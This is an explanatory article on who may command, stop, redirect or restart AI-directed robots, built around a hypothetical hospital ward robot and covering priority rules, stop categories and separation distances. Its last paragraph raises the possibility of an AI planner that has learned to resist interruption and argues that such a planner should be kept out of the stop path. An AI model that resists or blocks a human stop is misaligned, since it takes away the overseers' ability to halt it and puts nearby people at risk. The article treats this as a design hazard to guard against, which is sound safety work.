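# Human override and control authority over robots directed by AI

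## Who can command a robot, and what control authority means

A robot directed by AI moves according to the output of a learned model, called the *AI planner*. Most robots still repeat a stored program or follow a person's joystick commands, so it is usually clear who is in charge. This is often unclear with an AI-directed robot, because the planner continually turns goals and sensor data into new commands, and the goals may be given in ordinary speech and may come from several people and programs.

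*Control authority* is the recognised and technically enforced power to make a robot move, stop or change its task. "Recognised" means that the people who run the site have agreed who holds the power. "Technically enforced" means that the robot accepts commands from the holder and rejects them from others. A written rule does not give anyone control authority if the robot's software ignores it. Someone who finds a password also lacks control authority, even if the robot accepts their commands, because the site has not agreed that they should hold it. An *override* is an intervention that displaces the command the robot is currently following.

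### A robot on a hospital ward

In a hypothetical example, an AI planner directs a wheeled, one-armed robot that brings supplies from a storeroom to the bedside. A nurse, a patient, a remote operator, a fleet system and the manufacturer can all affect what the robot does.

Hospitals already use similar robots. The Robot Report, a trade news site, reported in August 2026 that more than 25 US hospitals had Diligent Robotics' Moxi, a mobile robot with an arm. Nurses can call it to carry lab samples or fetch items from central supply, according to Carilion Clinic's *Carilion Giles Community Hospital deploys collaborative robots to support nursing teams*. Those tasks are done away from patients, while the constructed robot's arm works within a patient's reach.

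| Party | Means of affecting the robot | Start it | Stop it | Redirect it | Change its limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Ward tablet, voice, stop button on the robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patient | Voice, stop button, pushing the arm away | Only by asking | Yes | Only by asking | No |
| Remote operator | Console with cameras and a joystick | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fleet system | Software that hands out deliveries to every robot in the building | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
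| Manufacturer | Software updates, remote service access | In service mode | Yes | In service mode | Yes |

The fleet system is easy to overlook because a person doesn't issue each of its commands. In *‘I’m mesmerized’*, a report by the public broadcaster WHYY on the robot Moxi in a Delaware hospital, Thomaz of Diligent described a future in which an entry in the electronic health record triggers a delivery without a nurse having to call the robot.

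### One command, from the goal to the motors

Suppose the nurse uses the tablet to request a dressing kit for bed 12. The fleet system picks a free robot and sends it the request as a goal.

The AI planner breaks the goal into steps: drive to the storeroom, find the kit, grasp it, drive to bed 12, put it on the table. Current systems often divide this work between two models. Parada (2026) described one such pair from Google DeepMind in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, works out the steps of a task and tracks progress, and a second model turns camera images and language into motor control. The reasoning model's technical summary, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text as the model's only output. The model therefore cannot move a joint by itself and depends on a lower-level part of the system to act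 on its text.

The motion controller comes next. It takes a movement such as "forward two metres, keep facing the door", compares it with the robot's measured position, and computes a target for each motor many times a second. *HODAgent* (2026) describes a humanoid whose control is split into three layers. An agent at the top selects a task-level action and afterwards checks the evidence to decide whether to continue, stop or replan. A planner in the middle produces motion commands. A whole-body controller at the bottom produces joint targets, which the motors turn into force.

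The *safety controller* sits beside this chain as separate, simpler equipment that can limit or stop motion whatever the AI planner commands. On the ward robot, it reads a laser scanner and the stop button. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, argues for this separation. It says that a model may propose a grasp or a path, but local controllers should enforce the limits on speed, force and workspace, and the task model should have no means of directly overriding collision protection. This is mainly because braking and collision response cannot tolerate the variable delays that are acceptable in planning.

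The separation is sometimes incomplete. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid that carries small parts between two stations in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A safety-rated controller outside the robot handles an emergency stop and a light curtain across the cell's open side. To stop the robot, the controller sends it a message over a safety-rated wireless link. The designers chose not to cut the power with a relay because the robot stands on legs. The decision to stop is independent of the robot's walking software, but carrying it out still depends on the robot.

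An AI planner can also stop the robot without a human command. Parada reported that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. This is useful, but it fails whenever the model fails, so it cannot replace a safety controller.

A person can step in at every stage of the chain. The nurse can cancel the request, or reject the plan before the robot begins it. The remote operator can bypass the AI planner and send joystick movements straight to the motion controller. Anyone within reach can press the stop button, which acts through the safety controller. An engineer can also lower the top speed that the safety controller allows, long before the robot receives a request. The further down the chain a person intervenes, the fewer parts have to work for the intervention to succeed. But the lower stages hold no information about the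 task, so the stop button can halt the arm but can't send the dressing kit to bed 14.

### Ability, permission, duty and responsibility

The table above lists what each party *can* do. Whether they are allowed to do it, required to do it, or accountable for the result are separate questions that people often confuse. Four cases on the same ward show how they differ.

A visitor who picks up a tablet that a nurse left unlocked has the ability to send the robot anywhere on the ward, but he has no permission to do so and nobody expects him to. If he puts the tablet down without using it, he has had no part in anything the robot does.

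Ward policy lets physiotherapists redirect the robot, but nobody has set up a login for the one who started on Monday. She has permission to redirect it but no way to do so. The policy doesn't require her to act, and the deliveries continue without her involvement.

A night safety officer must keep the robot out of the isolation rooms. Her office is in another building, her screen shows the robot's position several minutes late, and her instructions allow only the remote operator to command it. If the robot enters an isolation room, she has failed in a duty that she had neither the means nor the right to carry out. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the established term "responsibility-authority double bind" for the core of this problem, in which a person has a role but too little authority to perform it.

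If an engineer sets a robot arm's force limit too high and then leaves the manufacturer, the arm might bruise a patient a year later. By then, the engineer can't intervene, has no right to, and no longer has a duty to monitor the robot. But his setting helped cause the injury, and he may share responsibility for it.

Being able to override a robot takes more than having a button. John McDermid, writing as director of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), argued that people can override a system only where they have the time, knowledge and skills. Designers tend to miss his further condition that the knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system itself. A remote operator who sees only the AI planner's account of the scene has little basis for disagreeing with it and will probably approve the plan.

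How should the four fit together? *Meaningful human control* (2021) draws on earlier human-factors work for an ordering:

ability ≥ control authority ≥ responsibility

The title names a standard under which a system must respond to human reasons and its acts must be traceable to a person who understands it. No one should have authority over more than they can control, or responsibility for more than they have authority over. Suppose, for illustration, that the remote operator watches eight robots and needs ten seconds to understand a new scene, while the arm can reach a patient in two. She has a working stop button and the authority to press it, but she can't react in time to prevent that contact, so making her responsible for it by contract breaks the rule. The hospital could slow the arm, give her fewer robots, or make whoever chose the arm's speed responsible instead.

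The ordering is a design rule for responsibilities that an organisation assigns in advance, and using it as an excuse afterwards would be a mistake. The departed engineer has no authority today, but he still played a part in the injury. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) separates *role responsibility*, the duties assigned to a person, from *causal responsibility*, the person's actual influence on what happened. If an accident record mixes the two, blame will tend to fall on the person whose job title was closest to the accident. On a busy ward, four different people may well initiate a task, approve an escalation, perform the rescue and remain accountable. For clinical robots, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, recommended a clear allocation of roles so that the documentation shows who held each of these four.

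### Direct control, supervision and delegation

Under *direct control*, a person called the operator commands the robot's movements. The remote operator who steers the ward robot out of a lift with a joystick is in direct control, even from another city.

Under *supervision*, the machine produces the movements and a person has a right to intervene. Supervision takes two forms, which differ in what happens when the person does nothing. With a human *in the loop*, the machine prepares an action and waits for approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on security software, calls this "approved autonomy". If a nurse supervising a robot arm this way is called away, the arm stays where it is, which is only an inconvenience. With a human *on the loop*, the machine goes ahead while the person watches and may step in. The nurse's absence is then a hazard, because the arm keeps moving.

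The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery, distinguishes a driver, who is responsible for a machine's movement and may guide it by remote control, from a supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine. The supervisor may use the remote supervisory function to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The regulation does not list redirecting the machine to another task among these actions. The actions must be available only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and while its protective devices work. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off, and its control system must keep performing its safety functions even when a supervisor has ordered an action. CECheck's compliance guide, *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, explains that products that reach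 the market before 20 January 2027 can stay under the older Machinery Directive.

Under *full delegation*, people learn of the robot's individual actions only afterwards, if at all. McDermid argued that people still exercise control when they decide beforehand whether to let the system operate. If switching off is harmless, they need good grounds to believe that the system will switch itself off when it should. If switching off could cause harm, they need confidence that the system can keep working until it reaches a state of minimum risk, which is harder to show. This account is reasonable, but it relies heavily on a decision that a hospital may have made months earlier, before the robot's software changed.

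The ward robot might pass through all three arrangements in an hour: delegated in an empty corridor at night, supervised at the bedside, and directly controlled when it gets stuck. A person and a machine can also influence the same movement at the same time, as a rider and a horse both settle the path they take. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) develops this comparison at length. When the system combines the two commands into one, the arrangement is called *blending*.

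### Why a level of autonomy does not settle who is in charge

Engineers have long described these arrangements as levels on a scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the original ten-level version at MIT in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the bottom level, the human makes all the decisions. Around the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. One level higher, the computer carries out the action unless the human stops it in time. At the top level, the computer decides everything, including whether to tell the human.

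Many scales have followed. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) recounts a ten-level version for robots that runs from manual control to full automation. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, named five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. They also noted that a designer can choose the level separately from how capable the system is. This applies to robots too, so a very capable robot can still wait for approval.

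These scales describe how one human and one machine divide up a decision, which may be most of what one needs to know about a car with a single driver. On the ward, they leave out too much. A rule that the robot acts unless "the human" stops it in time doesn't specify whether that human is the nurse, the patient, or the operator monitoring eight robots.

A single level also doesn't show who holds each power, because different parties can start, stop, redirect and change the limits of a robot while its level stays the same. The patient can stop the arm but should not be able to send the robot to the pharmacy. The manufacturer can raise the force limit but is not present when the arm moves. The European supervisor can start and stop the machine, and can otherwise only bring it to safety.

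A level also does not establish permission for a particular act. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines the two separately, so a software agent may have permission to take part in an action and still face limits on how independently it proceeds. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, make the same distinction for robots. They attach the level to a grant that covers one robot, one class of task and one site, so a robot with wide freedom in a warehouse may have little in a care home. In their example, a resident says "Give me my insulin." The robot may be able to fetch it, but giving out medication is outside its grant, so it should decline and alert the nursing staff.

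Some actions can't be undone, whatever the level. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, independent of who approved it. Someone can easily retrieve a dressing kit that a robot left on the wrong table, but pulling out a patient's drip line is harder to reverse, even if a nurse approved it.

For the ward robot, a designer would do better to drop the single number and write down who holds each of the four powers, for which tasks, and under what conditions. Two holders could still act at once, such as when the nurse sends the robot to bed 12 while the remote operator is backing it out of the room. Industrial practice has a rule, known as the *single point of control*, that only one control station at a time may start the machine's motion.

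## Deciding whose command wins

When two commands conflict, a priority rule determines which one the robot follows. Single point of control provides only part of that rule, because the ward must still decide which station may start the robot, who may take control from that station, and who may stop the robot without having control.

### Writing the rules

A designer can work through five steps:

1. List the command sources. On the ward these are the nurse, the patient, the remote operator, the fleet system and the manufacturer, plus two on the robot itself, the AI planner and the safety controller. Scheduled jobs and software updates belong on the list too, since they can move the robot or alter how it moves while nobody is present.
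2. List the kinds of command: stop, slow, redirect, resume (which includes starting from rest) and change limits.
3. Rank the sources separately for each kind, since different parties hold each power.
4. Set time limits on commands and on holding control.
5. Decide what happens when the holder of control falls silent.

The ranking is less work than it looks, because stopping and slowing need no ranks. Suppose, for illustration, that the nurse caps the robot at 0.5 metres per second, the remote operator at 0.8 and the safety controller at 0.3. The robot can obey all three by taking the lowest:

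permitted speed = min(0.5, 0.8, 0.3) = 0.3 m/s

A stop command caps the robot's motion at zero. Rank matters for commands that add or redirect motion, and for deciding who may lift a cap that someone else set.

Permission for a robot to move should expire unless someone renews it, but a restriction should stay in force until someone lifts it. If restrictions expired too, a robot that a nurse had slowed beside a frail patient might speed up ten minutes later without anyone deciding that it should.

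### One station at a time

A 2020 draft of the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for industrial robots defined "single point of control" as an arrangement in which no other source of starting commands can override the one in use. The definition covers only starting commands, so it does not prevent a second person from stopping the robot.

The rule protects people who work within the robot's reach. *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy*, an article on an automation trade site, describes a technician who stands inside the guarded space, with the robot's motion enabled, to teach it positions. His main safeguard is the handheld control unit, or pendant, which protects him only if nobody outside can start the robot from another panel.

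ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) covers industrial robot applications and cells, and has clauses on single point of control, local and remote control, and restarting. Its scope excludes healthcare, so the ward robot's designer can borrow the principle but can't cite compliance with the standard as proof that the ward is safe.

Some manufacturers enforce the rule more strictly than others. Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* tells users not to operate its handheld Robot Stick and another local control device at the same time, which works only if people remember the instruction. ABB's *Operating manual OmniCore* (2020) admitted that the company could not guarantee single point of control in automatic mode, because outside programs could connect to the controller over the network.

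ABB's newer controller software, RobotWare 8, enforces the rule through *write access*. According to ABB Robotics' *Control Station*, only one station can hold write access at a time. A station needs it to start motion, change a program, change the safety configuration or pass control to another station. Write access covers the whole controller, so two stations can't divide control of the robot. ABB's list of actions that require write access doesn't include stopping.

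Each robot has at most one local station, usually the pendant that comes with it. Any other connected device or program, such as a control panel or a PC, is a remote station. The local station can take write access from a remote one at any time, in any operating mode. A remote station has to log in, register and request write access, which it can get only after someone has enabled external control on the pendant. If another remote station already holds write access, the requesting station can issue an appeal, and the holder may then release control or ignore the appeal.

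In *OmniCore RW 8.1*, a thread on ABB's user forum, a developer reported testing these rules on a simulated controller. A remote program could switch external control off, but he found no command that would let it switch external control back on. That leaves the decision to admit remote commands with a person at the robot. On a controller where he had never set a PIN, registration still required one but accepted any number, or even an empty entry. A site therefore shouldn't treat that PIN as proof of who is giving the commands.

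Local stations should usually take precedence because the person there can see the hazard, may be injured by it, and doesn't depend on a network. Rockwell Automation's *Local Mode Configuration Attribute* describes an exception, a motor drive setting that can prevent a local interface from taking control. This makes sense where machines have to move together and a technician who took control of one drive could jam the whole line.

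On a ward, "local" also needs a stricter definition than "nearby". The nurse's tablet isn't part of the robot, so under ABB's definitions it would count as a remote station even at the bedside. She could carry it down the corridor and command a robot she can't see. The system could grant the tablet local precedence only after she touches it to the robot, and end that precedence when she walks away.

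### What persistence costs

In RobotWare 8, write access persists by default after a controller restart, a change of operating mode or a loss of communication. ABB's earlier, stricter arrangements could require a program that held control to send a regular signal, called a heartbeat. If the signal stopped for longer than a set interval (two seconds by default), the robot's program stopped and its motors switched off. In manual mode, according to ABB's *Operating manual* (2021), a remote user's access ended when the user disconnected or the person holding the pendant withdrew that access.

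When control authority persists, a brief network fault doesn't let another station take over the robot mid-task, and everyone knows who is in charge after a restart.

The drawback is that a station with a dead link can't answer an appeal, so no other remote station can gain control until somebody walks to the robot and takes it locally. That takes seconds on a staffed ward and perhaps half an hour in a locked depot at night. A holder can also block others by forgetting to release control. In *Determining Write Access*, another thread on ABB's forum, a user admitted to always forgetting to release write access and asked for a signal to show that someone had it. The return of the old holder is the drawback that worries me least in a factory and most in a hospital.

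 A station that reconnects after ten minutes may still hold the right to start a robot that people have since walked up to.

ABB provides an optional setting in the registration call that makes a remote station give up write access automatically when its link fails. The programmer of the remote application chooses the setting, but the people at the site bear the consequences, so the site should specify in writing which setting to use.

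When the holder of control goes silent, a designer should decide separately whether the robot keeps moving, whether the holder keeps the right to command it, and who may claim that right next. For the ward robot, a sensible rule would be to bring it to a safe state, reserve control for the previous holder for 30 seconds (an illustrative figure), and then leave control vacant until an authorised person claims it. If control passed automatically to the next source in the ranking, a network fault could start the robot.

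### A priority multiplexer

Many mobile robots settle conflicts with a simpler device, a *priority multiplexer*, which receives several streams of commands and passes on one. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a widely used collection of open-source robot software that includes a multiplexer called twist_mux. It works roughly as follows:

```
when a command arrives from source s:
    record the arrival time for s
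    set aside sources whose last command is older than their timeout
    set aside sources whose priority is below an active lock
    if s has the highest priority among those left:
        send its command to the motors
    otherwise:
        discard it
```

In the documentation's example, autonomous navigation has a priority of 10, a keyboard 90, and a joystick and a tablet 100 each. All have timeouts of 0.5 seconds. Suppose navigation sends "forward" every tenth of a second and an operator takes over with the joystick. The times below are illustrative.

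| Time (s) | Event | What the multiplexer passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | Navigation sends "forward" | Forward |
| 2.05 | Operator pulls the joystick back | Backward |
| 2.10 | Navigation sends "forward" | Nothing, because the joystick outranks it |
| 3.05 | Joystick sends its last command before its link fails | Backward |
| 3.50 | Navigation sends "forward" | Nothing, because the joystick's command is only 0.45 s old |
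| 3.60 | Navigation sends "forward" | Forward, because the joystick timed out at 3.55 |

The operator's command wins, but she then loses control without choosing to. At 3.60 the robot drives back towards whatever made her intervene, because the timeout returns control to the navigation software when she stops sending commands. A shorter timeout, such as the 0.2 seconds in the sample configuration of ROS's *twist mux controller*, returns control even sooner.

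A lock fixes this. In the documentation's example, a "pause navigation" lock with priority 100 blocks navigation but leaves the joystick working. If touching the joystick also set the lock, the robot would wait after the link failed until someone cleared the lock. Locks can have their own timeouts, which work the opposite way, engaging the lock when the program behind it stops sending.

The multiplexer has two further weaknesses that matter on a ward. First, it ranks a stop sent as an ordinary zero-speed command like any other command, so a joystick's "forward" overrides a keyboard's "stop". Stops therefore need a path that bypasses the ranking. Second, it accepts equal priorities, as with the joystick and tablet above, although the documentation advises against them. The outcome of a tie depends on software details that nobody on the site agreed to. ROS's *Changelog for package twist_mux*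 shows that the developers added warnings about priority settings in February 2026.

### An override that stays within limits

A multiplexer chooses one source of commands, but some robots blend the operator's commands with the machine's, so an override has to remove the machine's share. Chen, Xu and colleagues built an override of this kind into a two-armed robot that drills holes, places brackets and drives screws (*A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, 2026). They tested it on a laboratory mock-up of a building façade with ten novice operators, who guided the arms using a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers.

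In normal shared operation, the robot follows a weighted sum:

blended command = α × human command + β × autonomous command, where α + β = 1

The designers fix the weights in advance for each stage of a task. The final command then depends on which of three conditions holds:

- If an emergency stop or safety interlock is active, the command is zero.
- If the operator is squeezing the override grip, the command is the human command after a safety filter.
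- Otherwise, it is the blended command after the same filter.

Suppose α, the weight on the operator's command, is 0.3. The operator pushes a drill to the right at 10 centimetres per second while the autonomous controller pushes it left at the same speed. The blended command is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, so the drill moves left at 4 centimetres per second, against her hand. Squeezing the grip removes the autonomous command, and the drill moves right. If the filter caps speed at 6 centimetres per second, the drill moves right at that speed.

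The filter enforces limits on workspace, speed, force and contact for both human and autonomous commands. Depending on the violation, it can trim the command, reject it, stop the robot or pull the tool back. Chen and colleagues thus rank the emergency stop first, the limits second, the operator third and the autonomous controller last. Ranking the limits above the operator is right when they protect someone from the tool, but it can be wrong when the only way out of danger is to exceed a limit.

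The grip sets a flag in the robot's ordinary software, so the override works only if that software is working. The emergency stop has a separate hardware and software interlock and suppresses every motor command. A command of zero may or may not leave people safe, depending on what the arms are holding at the time.

### Many may stop, few may restart

The rules so far treat stopping and starting differently, and the case for doing so rests on costs and on information. Let *c* be the cost of a needless stop and *H* the cost of an injury. A person who thinks that harm has probability *p* should stop the robot when

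p × H > c, or p > c / H

Suppose a needless stop wastes four minutes of staff time and the hospital would give up 4,000 minutes to prevent an injury. Stopping the robot is then justified when the chance of injury is at least one in a thousand, so a vague suspicion is reason enough to press the button. By the same figures, if waiting another four minutes would settle the doubt, a person should restart the robot only when at least 99.9% sure that it is safe.

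Stopping a robot and restarting it require different knowledge. A patient who feels a robot arm pressing on her leg knows enough to stop it. To restart it, someone must know that her leg is clear, that nobody is reaching in from the other side, and that whoever pressed the stop button no longer objects. One person at a distant console rarely knows all of this.

Mistaken stops take little staff time if each affects only one robot. Suppose that 30 people come within reach of the ward robot each day, and each presses the button by mistake once in 60 days. That makes one mistaken stop every two days which, at four minutes each, takes an average of two minutes of staff time a day. If every button halted all ten robots in the building and each needed its own reset, the average would be 20 minutes a day. These figures are also illustrative, but they show why a bystander's stop should affect only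 the robot in front of them. Frequent nuisance stops also give staff a reason to disable the button.

The hospital needs a different defence against malicious stops. It should require a login for remote stops and record who sent them, but always let anyone press the physical button without logging in. A person pressing the button has to stand beside the robot, where others can see them, and can disrupt one delivery at a time, whereas someone who can send stops over the network could halt the whole fleet from another country.

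The asymmetry no longer holds when stopping is itself dangerous. A robot that halts across a doorway can delay a resuscitation team, and one supporting a patient's weight may leave the patient trapped if it halts. People still need an unrestricted right to interrupt the robot in these cases, but the interruption has to bring it to a safe state, which may require further movement.

Restarting is more complicated when an AI plans the robot's actions, because the plan may depend on where a chair or a hand was before the stop. In its 2020 draft, ISO described a protective stop as one that retains the program logic to make restarting easier, which suits a robot that repeats a fixed program. The ward robot should instead keep its goal but discard its plan and look at the scene again.

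### Two commands of equal rank

Ranks can't settle a dispute between two nurses, or between two remote operators with the same permissions. *Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) offers a way to analyse such cases. It treats anything that two parties might both want, such as a robot's steering, as a *resource*, and defines three rights over it. *Access* lets a party use the resource when it is free. *Preemption* lets a party take it from the other. A *control guarantee* means the other party can't take it away.

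If two nurses have access but can't preempt each other, the first keeps the robot until she releases it. Mercier and colleagues call this cooperation, though the second nurse is left waiting if the first forgets to let go. If both can preempt, they can keep taking the steering from each other indefinitely, which Mercier and colleagues call competition and consider inefficient or even dangerous. In these terms, ABB lets its local station preempt remote ones but gives remote stations only access relative to one another.

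*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 13 operators each completed a run with a simulated rescue robot under each of two control schemes. The older scheme used mutual preemption, meaning that the operator and an AI agent had equal authority to seize control. When an operator left the planned route to inspect something, the agent could mistake this for bad driving and take over, and the operator would then take control back. In the newer scheme, the agent checked its rules in a fixed order and followed the first that applied. It took over a moving robot if a webcam showed that the operator wasn't paying attention to the screen, but didn't intervene if the operator seemed to be exploring on purpose.

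| Average per run | Equal authority | Ranked rules |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Changes of control | 28.15 | 16.38 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |

The runs took about the same time under both schemes. The newer scheme also had information about the operator's attention and intentions that the older one lacked, so its better results can't be attributed to the ordering of the rules alone. But eight of the 13 operators had collisions under equal authority, and they mostly blamed the struggle for control.

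People can also fail to notice that they are in a conflict with a robot. Mercier and colleagues asked 14 people to steer a ground robot by remote control and identify targets. Partway through, a simulated battery failure made the robot start driving back to base, and three indicators on the screen showed the change. Ten people kept trying to identify targets without understanding why the robot was resisting them, though several of them had looked at one or two of the indicators. In a second experiment with 12 people, the system replaced the camera view for four seconds with a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning. Ten handed over control at once. The other two understood the message but thought they had time to stay.

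The groups were small and took part in separate experiments, but the difference is large enough to guide a design. Whoever loses control should see, where they are already looking, that they have lost it, who has it now and why.

The mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, is a harder case because neither aircraft could stop. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height. An air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued a command to climb, while the matching system on the Boeing issued a command to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, and the Boeing's crew followed their system. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

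The crew received conflicting instructions from a person and a machine, but their problem was the same as that of a robot given opposite commands by two nurses. Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that the rules for using the avoidance system were incomplete and partly contradictory. Simple tie-break rules would not have helped. The controller's instruction came first, so obeying the first command leads to the collision, and so does obeying the human over the machine. Obeying the latest command would have changed which instruction to follow several times in under a minute.

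Ranking the avoidance system first would have worked because the two aircraft's systems had coordinated their advice, so that one would climb while the other descended. One crew obeyed the controller instead, which broke a plan that depended on both aircraft, and the same reasoning applies to robots. The controller didn't know about the advice because his equipment didn't display it. International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow the system even when a controller contradicts it.

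Two ward robots that meet in a corridor could have the same problem. If the fleet system sends one to the left and the other to the right, and a nurse then redirects the first, the second must stop or replan immediately. An override has to reach every machine whose plan relied on the command it replaced.

Unlike aircraft, ward robots can usually wait. When two nurses disagree, the one who holds control should keep it, and the other should be able to stop the robot and appeal. If they can't agree, the robot should stay in its safe state until the nurse in charge of the shift decides.

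### The ward robot's priority table

The table below applies these rules to the ward robot. "Bedside nurse" means a nurse who has logged in and touched the tablet to the robot, and "desk nurse" means one who sends a request from elsewhere. "Slow" means setting a temporary cap below the safety controller's limits, and "change limits" means changing those limits. All times are illustrative.

| Command | Who may give it | Who wins | How long it lasts | If the source falls silent |
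|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Anyone at the robot, by button; the patient also by voice or by pushing the arm; every other source | Any stop beats any command to move | Until an authorised person or system resets it | The stop remains |
| Slow | Every source; the patient by voice | The lowest speed | Until the source that set it, or the bedside nurse, lifts it; nobody can lift the safety controller's cap | The cap remains |
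| Redirect, including joystick driving | Bedside nurse, remote operator, desk nurse, fleet system; the AI planner only chooses steps within the task; the patient may ask a nurse | The earliest in that order; between equals, the current holder | A delivery request lapses after 15 minutes; joystick control needs constant renewal | Under joystick control, the robot goes to a safe state, and control becomes vacant after 30 seconds; an accepted delivery continues |
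| Resume after a person's stop | Bedside nurse, after checking around the robot | The bedside nurse, unless anyone presses stop again | One restart | The robot stays stopped |
| Resume after a protective stop | Bedside nurse; remote operator if the cameras show the whole area and no patient is within reach | The bedside nurse | One restart | The robot stays stopped |
| Resume after a fleet stop, such as a traffic hold | Fleet system, if no other stop is active; bedside nurse | The bedside nurse | One restart | The robot stays stopped |
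| Change limits | Manufacturer, in service mode, with the hospital's written approval and no patient nearby | The hospital, which can refuse | Until the next approved change | The old limits remain if the change is incomplete |

The manufacturer can also move the robot in service mode. In that mode, a technician beside the robot takes the bedside nurse's place in the table, and the fleet system can't send the robot work.

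Suppose a nurse at the desk asks for a dressing kit at bed 12 while the remote operator is backing the robot out of a room. Her request waits, and her tablet shows that the operator is driving. If she is standing beside the robot and has touched her tablet to it, she takes control. The robot halts before it accepts the new goal, and the operator's camera view shows who took over. If she sees the robot about to hit a drip stand, she can press the stop button whatever her rank. The operator can't undo that stop from the console, so if the nurse is called to another patient, the robot waits in the doorway until a nurse comes to check it.

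## Building a stop that leaves people safe

When a nurse presses the stop button on a ward robot, its motors can lose power at once, brake and then lose power, or brake and stay powered. The right choice depends on what the motors were holding up. The designers have to choose in advance because the nurse won't have time to.

### Kinds of stop

A person triggers an *emergency stop* to avert danger. A safeguard triggers a *protective stop* automatically, for example when a laser scanner detects a leg too close to the robot's wheels. A *normal stop* ends work that was going as planned, such as a delivery that a nurse no longer needs.

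IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors at once. On most arms, springs then clamp the brakes that electricity was holding open.
- Category 1 slows the machine under control and cuts the power once it is at rest.
- Category 2 slows the machine under control and leaves the power on, so the motors keep holding their position.

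A category 0 stop relies on the fewest parts, but it isn't always the shortest. A wheeled robot without mechanical brakes will coast when its motors lose power, and a fast arm that halts abruptly may throw what it was carrying. In a common form of category 1, the ordinary motion controller brakes the robot while a safety-rated timer runs. When the time is up, the power goes off, whether or not the braking worked.

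| Stop | Trigger | Permitted categories | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | A person | 0 or 1 | Release the button, reset, then start |
| Protective | A safeguard | 0, 1 or 2 | Usually reset, then start; automatically in limited cases |
| Normal | An operator or the task program | 0, 1 or 2 | An ordinary start command |

An emergency stop must end with the power off, so a robot that needs power to stay upright can fall. A protective stop can leave the power on if a monitoring system checks that the robot stays still. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the US workplace safety regulator's technical manual, describes this arrangement. Keeping the power on lets work resume sooner and reduces wear on the switching hardware. Any movement during the standstill triggers an immediate stop. The chapter follows a US standard from 2012,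 so some of its terms are outdated.

### How far away people have to be

No robot stops instantly, so a protective stop has to begin while the person is still some distance away. Engineers call the method *speed and separation monitoring*, and ISO put the distance calculation in a binding annex of its 2025 standard for industrial robot applications. In simplified form:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowances

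Suppose a nurse walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot drives towards her at 1.0. The scanner and safety controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. Before allowances, the distance is:

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 m

Most of that distance is the nurse's own walking, because she keeps moving while the robot brakes. Slowing the robot shortens its braking distance and also gives her less time to walk before it stops. At half the speed and with the same braking force, it stops in 0.2 seconds and 0.05 metres, and the total distance falls to 0.58 metres.

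The allowances can be as large as the rest of the sum. One covers intrusion, which is how far part of a body can get towards the robot before the sensor detects it. A scanner near the floor detects the nurse's shins when her outstretched hand is already well ahead of them. Others cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Adding 0.85 metres for an arm and 0.1 for measurement error (illustrative figures) increases the stopping separation from 1.1 metres to 2.05. In a corridor 2.4 metres wide, the robot would stop nearly every time someone walked past.

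OSHA notes that many applications combine separation monitoring with limits on force. The robot runs fast when nobody is near and slows down as someone approaches, until any contact would be too gentle to injure them. I can't see another approach working in a hospital corridor.

The distance also changes as the robot ages and its equipment changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that a new tool or payload alters the braking distance, so the robot should then get new operating limits and be validated again. OSHA advises employers to recheck stopping performance and to compare the checksum of the safety settings with the one from the last inspection. A checksum is a short code computed from the settings, so a different code means the settings have changed.

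### Keeping the AI planner out of the stop path

The *stop path* is everything between the button or scanner and the brakes. On the ward robot, pressing the button opens two separate circuits. If either one opens, the safety controller cuts power to the motors and springs close the brakes. Both circuits carry current while the robot runs, so a broken wire has the same effect as a pressed button.

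If the stop signal had to pass through the AI planner, the fault that made someone press the button could also block the stop. Keeping the planner out of the signal's path also protects against a planner that has learned to resist interruption.

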